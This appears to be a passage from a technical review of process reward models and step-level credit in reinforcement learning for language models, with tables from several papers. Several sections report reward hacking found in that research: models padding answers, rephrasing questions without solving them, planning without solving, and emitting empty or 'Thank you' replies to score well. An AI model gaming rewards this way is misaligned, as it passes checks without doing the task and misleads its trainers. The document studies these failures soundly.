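| BFCLv3, 90% | 370 | 37 | 90% |
| Tau2-Bench, 80% | 690 | 179 | 74% |
| BFCLv3, 80% | 560 | 129 | 77% |

If the probabilities were calibrated when they passed the cutoff, the accuracy would be at least as high as the cutoff. In three of the four rows, the accuracy is lower, so the predictor is overconfident. The 90% cutoff saved 20% of the steps on Tau2-Bench and 16% on BFCLv3, and the 80% cutoff roughly doubled those savings.

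Part of the overconfidence may come from training on equal numbers of successes and failures. If only 10% of attempts at a task succeed, the odds of success are one-ninth of those in the training data, so a 90% rating that would be accurate on an even mix corresponds to a 50% chance of success.

On AgentClinic, a set of simulated medical cases, the predictions were close to guessing at every cutoff. Some of this is unavoidable, because even a perfect forecaster could not be confident before the diagnosis about a run that can end in either a right or a wrong one. When agents rewrote only their final diagnosis ten times, 17% to 34% of runs, depending on the model, produced a real mix of right and wrong diagnoses.

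The researchers also used Precog-RM to save computation while training an agent with GRPO, a method that compares 16 attempts at each task and reinforces the better ones. An attempt stopped early received the predicted result as its reward. The agent, an 8-billion-parameter model, solved 20.8% of the test tasks before training. Each row below averages three training runs.

| Stopping rule | Computation saved | Tasks solved after training |
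|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | None | 35.0% |
| 80% cutoff, 4 of 16 attempts always finish | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| 80% cutoff, example runs collected in advance | 47.3% | 31.9% |
| 70% cutoff, example runs collected in advance | 63.0% | 28.3% |

Results were about three percentage points lower with 47% less computation, but they varied by a similar amount between training runs, so the true drop could be zero or considerably more. The drop at the 70% cutoff is larger, as one would expect if wrong predictions were starting to damage training.

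Before these experiments, the researchers replayed completed training runs to see what early stopping would have done. At the 80% cutoff, the predicted rewards were 0.04 too low on average, so at least four of every 100 attempts must have been successes that the rule would have stopped as failures. Because most attempts at these tasks failed, training on equal numbers of successes and failures should have raised the predictions, so it can't be the only source of error.

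## What do wrong estimates do to training with step-level rewards?

A wrong estimate during decoding harms one answer, but during training it changes the model that produces every later answer. Developers who reward individual steps must first decide whether the reward measures if the step is correct or how likely the answer is to succeed after it. A step can score high on one measure and low on the other.

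Suppose a model has to find the remainder of 7¹⁰¹ on division by 5, which is 2. Two attempts start like this:

- **Step A:** "7² = 49, 7³ = 343 and 7⁴ = 2,401. Keep multiplying by 7."
- **Step B:** "7 leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 5, and the remainders of its powers repeat every four."

Everything in A is true, but 97 multiplications remain, and the last one produces an 86-digit number. B uses the right method but has the wrong remainder (it should be 2). Suppose the model usually detects the error when it checks its work.

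| | Is the step correct? | Chance of success after it |
|---|---|---|
| Step A | 1 | 0.05 |
| Step B | 0 | 0.80 |

If the problem used 7¹⁰⁰ instead, B would lead to the right answer even with its mistake uncorrected, because 2¹⁰⁰ and 3¹⁰⁰ both leave a remainder of 1.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues for judging steps by correctness rather than by probability of success. A step's correctness doesn't depend on which policy continues from it, but its probability of success does. Anyone who wants to rely on a proof also needs its steps to be right. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) raises the concern, as a conjecture, that when training rewards only the final answer, guessing an answer and then checking it always beats giving up, and the reward doesn't distinguish a guess from a derivation.

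Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that step-level rewards should be based on success in reaching the answer rather than on the correctness of each step. A model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on the way to an answer, and a reward for correctness discourages them. *ConsensusBench* (2026) similarly argues that correctness labels reward agreement with an annotated solution, whether or not the step contributes to the answer.

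### What rollout labels teach

Zhang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team trained PRMs with 7 billion parameters on three kinds of step labels. For the first, they ran eight continuations from each step and counted the step as correct if any succeeded. For the second, a larger language model judged the steps of the same solutions. The third came from PRM800K, a public dataset of human judgments.

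They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, where a PRM has to find the first wrong step in a solution or indicate that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. They also had each PRM choose the best of eight answers to each problem from seven other benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Finding errors (F1) | Correct answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
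| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses between the last two columns, but the differences in the last column are small. Taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, better than all three PRMs. The 16-point gap in finding errors is much stronger evidence.

Solutions that reach correct answers through faulty reasoning help explain the reversal, because a test that checks only final answers doesn't penalize a PRM for missing the errors in them. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the PRM trained on human labels found the error 38.2% of the time, averaged over four sets of problems. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found it 3.8% of the time.

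The two targets also call for different ways of scoring a whole answer. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, it makes sense to multiply the scores or take the lowest. A success probability already accounts for the whole prefix, so the last one is the natural score for the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, and that the product or minimum worked better for the others.

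They also recommend yes-or-no labels over success rates, which did worse once they had removed doubtful data. One of their reasons is that a success rate gives a correct step a label below 1 if the rest of the problem is hard. This is a fault only if the label is meant to measure correctness, since a forecast of success should be lower when the remaining steps are hard.

They trained their final PRM only on solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was. In an earlier test, this filter had kept about 40% of the data. The 7-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 73.5 and chose correct answers 67.6% of the time. Park and colleagues found that the same PRM's scores were far too high as forecasts of success, so a PRM trained this way can be good at finding errors without being a calibrated value model.

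*The Weakest Link Tells It All* does without step labels and learns errors from final outcomes. Its PRM gives each prefix a probability p of containing an error, then combines these into one prediction that the final answer is wrong:

prediction = Σ w × p, where each w is proportional to e^(p/α) and the w's add up to 1

For error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the prediction is 0.52 with α = 1 and 0.90 with α = 0.1, so a small α comes close to taking the maximum. A PRM trained with the maximum itself learned to give meaningful scores only at the last prefix, because that prefix alone is enough to predict the outcome. This happened even though the maximum seems to suit proofs, which a single error can ruin.

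With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method had an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the next-best method that learns from outcomes. The researchers chose α on one of the four test sets. Without that set, the averages are 37.3 and 36.2, so the lead is small. The lead was larger with a 3-billion-parameter model, at 37.6 to 30.9. Training on human labels still works better. The method also assumes that a solution with a correct answer has no wrong steps, which is false in cases like the 7¹⁰⁰ example.

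### How a step reward changes the model

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a *policy gradient*. The model writes an answer, and training then adjusts its parameters in the direction

Σ over steps of (credit for the step) × ∇ log P(step | prefix)

The second factor is the direction that makes the step more likely. The update therefore makes a step more likely if its credit is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the credit.

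If only the outcome is rewarded, every step in an answer gets the same credit, usually the outcome reward minus its average. If steps are rewarded too, a step's credit is normally the sum of the rewards from that step onward, minus a baseline.

Suppose a value model rates an answer 0.5 before the first step, 0.6 after it and 0.8 after the second, and the third step completes the answer correctly. The table shows what happens if the model writing the answer adds two steps after the second that only restate the problem, and what happens if the answer is wrong.

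| Answer | Ratings after each step | Sum of changes | Sum of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | +0.5 | 2.4 |
| Correct, padded | 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 1 | +0.5 | 4.0 |
| Wrong | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| Wrong, padded | 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | −0.5 | 3.0 |

If each step's reward is the change in estimated value, the rewards add up to the outcome minus the starting estimate, as with win probability added, so padding an answer with extra steps doesn't raise its total reward. Summing the ratings themselves can give a padded wrong answer a higher total than a short correct one, even when every rating is accurate.

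According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models trained on step rewards often repeat early steps that earn partial credit. The paper's reward deducts 0.3 from an answer that repeats itself without reaching the solution.

Summing step rewards can also create the opposite bias, toward short proofs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a step reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct, which is never above zero. If every step is rated 90% likely to be correct, the rewards sum to −1.05 for a ten-step proof and −0.53 for a five-step proof.

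### Three errors and their effects

Now suppose each step's credit is the change in rating from before the step to after it, with the real outcome as the last rating. The table shows three kinds of error applied to the correct three-step answer above. In the last row, the value model doubles the log-odds of every estimate, which pushes each one toward 0 or 1.

| Ratings | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | Credit for steps 1, 2 and 3 |
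|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.10, +0.20, +0.20 |
| All 0.10 too high | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.10, +0.20, +0.10 |
| Only the last 0.15 too high | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.10, +0.35, +0.05 |
| Exaggerated | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.94 | +0.19, +0.25, +0.06 |

A constant overestimate of 0.10 does no lasting harm when each step's credit is the change in estimated value. The error cancels out of every credit except the last, where it subtracts 0.10 whether the ending is right or wrong. Lowering the credit of all the alternatives by the same amount doesn't change the average update, because their probabilities must add up to 1 and so can't all fall together. If the reward were instead the sum of the steps' ratings, the same overestimate would add 0.10 to the reward for each extra step.

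An error confined to late steps would be harmless for the same reason if all answers had the same length, but the model chooses when to stop, so the error can change how much it writes. Suppose the model can answer now, with a 60% chance of being right, or first write another step that leaves the chance at 60%. If the value model rates the longer prefix 75%, the extra step gets a credit of +0.15 even though it didn't improve the chance. The final step then loses 0.15, but this loss is the same however the model finishes the longer answer, so the bias toward writing more remains. Late ratings that are too low push the model toward stopping early.

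Exaggerated estimates, which are too close to 0% or 100%, keep the sign of each change in value but distort its size. Changes near 50% roughly double, while those near 0% or 100% almost disappear. A step that raises the chance of solving a hard problem from 5% to 10% should get a credit of 0.05 but gets about 0.01, so training reinforces progress least on the hardest problems.

For agents, exaggerated ratings can also reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose a search is equally likely to lead to a 94% or a 30% chance of success, for an average of 62%, while a safer action always leads to a 60% chance. The search is slightly better, but the exaggerated ratings average 58% for the search and 69% for the safer action.

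A developer can avoid all three biases by making each step's credit the outcome minus the rating before the step, because any error in that rating is then the same for every possible next step. This makes training noisier, since each step's credit now includes the luck of everything that follows. If the ratings are exact, both kinds of credit give the same update on average. Accurate values for the model's own policy therefore reduce noise without changing the training objective.

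### Learned values against rollouts

The best-known test of this is the 2024 paper *VinePPO*, which compared two ways of estimating values inside *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. Ordinary PPO trains a value network alongside the language model. VinePPO instead ran nine rollouts from each step and kept everything else the same, including settings tuned for ordinary PPO. The paper compared the two methods on models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems.

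The rollouts made each round of training up to five times slower for the smaller model and twice as slow for the larger one. But on the harder set of problems, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the updates and a third of the time with the smaller model. With the larger model, it took about a third of the updates and two thirds of the time.

To find out why, the researchers measured the true value of each prefix with 256 rollouts. When they sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix, the value network picked the best one only slightly more often than chance for most of training. Yet it explained 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes, which is a good score on a standard measure of how well a value network is trained. It could score that well just by recognizing which problems were easy.

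Estimates from nine rollouts are noisy too, but their errors are random and average out over many updates, while a network can repeat the same error every time. In a comparison of one, three and nine rollouts per step, more rollouts gave better results.

The weakness of value networks has outlasted those models, as the near-chance results in the 2026 study that introduced TPPO show.

### Rewarding progress under another policy

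Setlur and colleagues looked for a step reward that adds information to the outcome. They concluded that it should be the change in success probability under a different policy, which they call the *prover*. The effective credit for a step is

value under the model being trained + α × change in value under the prover

where α sets the weight of the second term.

A prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of success after a good step and 5% after a bad one, a difference of 5 points. If the prover makes four attempts and succeeds when any of them is right, its chances are 34.4% and 18.5%, a difference of about 16 points. With 100 attempts, it would almost always succeed from either step, and the difference would fall below one point.

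Adding progress rewards when training language models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics raised accuracy by more than 7% over training on outcome rewards alone, and the models reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The smaller model was the better prover for both, although it soon became weaker than the models in training. Rewards based on it were useful because they distinguished good steps from bad ones, even when the prover was less reliable at solving the problems.

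Another experiment rewarded each step with a strong prover's raw value instead of the change in value. The trained model learned to rephrase the question and never solve it. A strong prover can succeed from a rephrased question, so each rephrasing earned a high value, as the padding did in the table of summed ratings.

These results also date from 2024, and the method still needs rollouts to train the model that predicts progress. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) introduces a different reward because robots can't restart at will from each state, and reports that this reward performs better.

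### Sums and minimums

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the *reward hacking* in this kind of training, where the model finds ways to score well without doing the task, to summing PRM scores. They trained a PRM on human judgments of correctness and used it to reward three language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems.

Their remedy replaces the sum of later scores with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get zero. Take a wrong answer with two steps of sensible planning and two faulty steps of calculation:

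| Step | PRM score | Credit from summing | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Planning | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Calculation | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Calculation | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Adding up the step-level rewards favors planning and penalizes the attempt to solve the problem. In the experiments, models trained this way learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the average score on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

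The minimum kept training stable for much longer. The table gives results for the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Reward | Average, five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Verified answers only | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| PRM only, minimum | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| PRM, plus verified answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |

Most of the combined reward's lead comes from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems, where it scored 82.5% and the other two rewards scored 60%. The researchers also reported the best saved version from each run, which favors lucky results. But the combined reward also led by 2 to 4 points with the other two base models. Training with PRM rewards took about 30% as many updates as training with verified answers to reach the same accuracy on MATH500.

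The minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. With the PRM alone, the model began producing replies such as "Thank you" or empty replies at around update 270. The PRM reads from left to right, so its high scores for the harmless words couldn't reflect the missing solution. Verified answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this, because an empty reply then received no reward on those problems.

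Training can fail even when a checker verifies the final answers. In a run that doubled the PRM's rewards, some long, repetitive answers passed the checker because their final results were right, and training collapsed within five updates.

Using the minimum score suits this PRM because its scores measure correctness. If the scores were success probabilities, the minimum could penalize a correct answer for starting from a difficult position. For example, if the probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 1, the minimum is 0.2, and the two steps that solved the problem get no credit.

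### Why DeepSeek-R1 went without PRMs

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, showed how far a model could get without step rewards. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on reasoning problems with simple rules that checked the final answer and its format. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and every step of an answer received the same credit:

credit = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

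If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and format doesn't affect the reward, every step in a correct answer gets +1.73 and every step in a wrong one gets −0.58. Training therefore reinforces a bad step in a correct answer along with the good ones. Even so, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek-AI gives three reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks, whether they score steps or outcomes: they are open to reward hacking in large-scale training, take a lot of computation to retrain, and complicate the training process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, adds that in early attempts with process reward models, it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

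For tasks such as writing, where no rule can check the answer, DeepSeek-R1 used learned reward models. The developers limited those rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final stage because longer use could lead to reward hacking. They published no direct comparison between process reward models and outcome rewards at that scale, so R1's success with outcome rewards is only indirect evidence against process reward models.

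In 2026, *ConsensusBench* still describes outcome rewards as the dominant approach, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* calls the use of PRMs in reinforcement learning an open problem. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that each additional reward gives the model something new to exploit.

### Do the important steps look important?

Every method that scores steps from their text assumes that the text shows which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* by running 50 continuations from each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems. They counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the model's chance of reaching the solution's final answer, right or wrong, by more than 10 percentage points.

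In one solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first remark changed nothing. The second, which sounded much the same, led it to find a sign error and raised its chance of reaching the correct final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Only 1.8% of the steps written by the main model, Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode, were consequential. The researchers asked other language models to find them and measured how well each one ranked consequential steps above the rest. Even the best scored only a ninth of what the noise in the rollouts would have allowed. Models trained specifically for this did better, but mainly on wrong answers:

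| Answers | Trained models' score | Limit set by rollout noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.28–0.30 | about 0.6 |
| Correct | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

The researchers suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than key insights. Wrong answers also often appeared only when the model stated its final answer, where they are easy to find. A PRM with the same weakness would be better at penalizing harmful steps than at rewarding the ones that solved the problem.

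Importance in this sense also differs from correctness and from logical necessity. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression that it can always solve. Working out one part of the expression is necessary, but it gets zero credit because the model would have done it anyway, so the chance of success doesn't change. The same step would get full credit under a correctness label.

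If so few steps matter, small errors in the estimates can outweigh the real credit. Suppose a 100-step answer has two steps that each change the chance of success by 30 points, and the other 98 don't affect it. The squared credits add up to 0.18. If each rating has an independent error of 5 points, the errors add about 0.5 to that total, nearly three times what the two important steps contribute.
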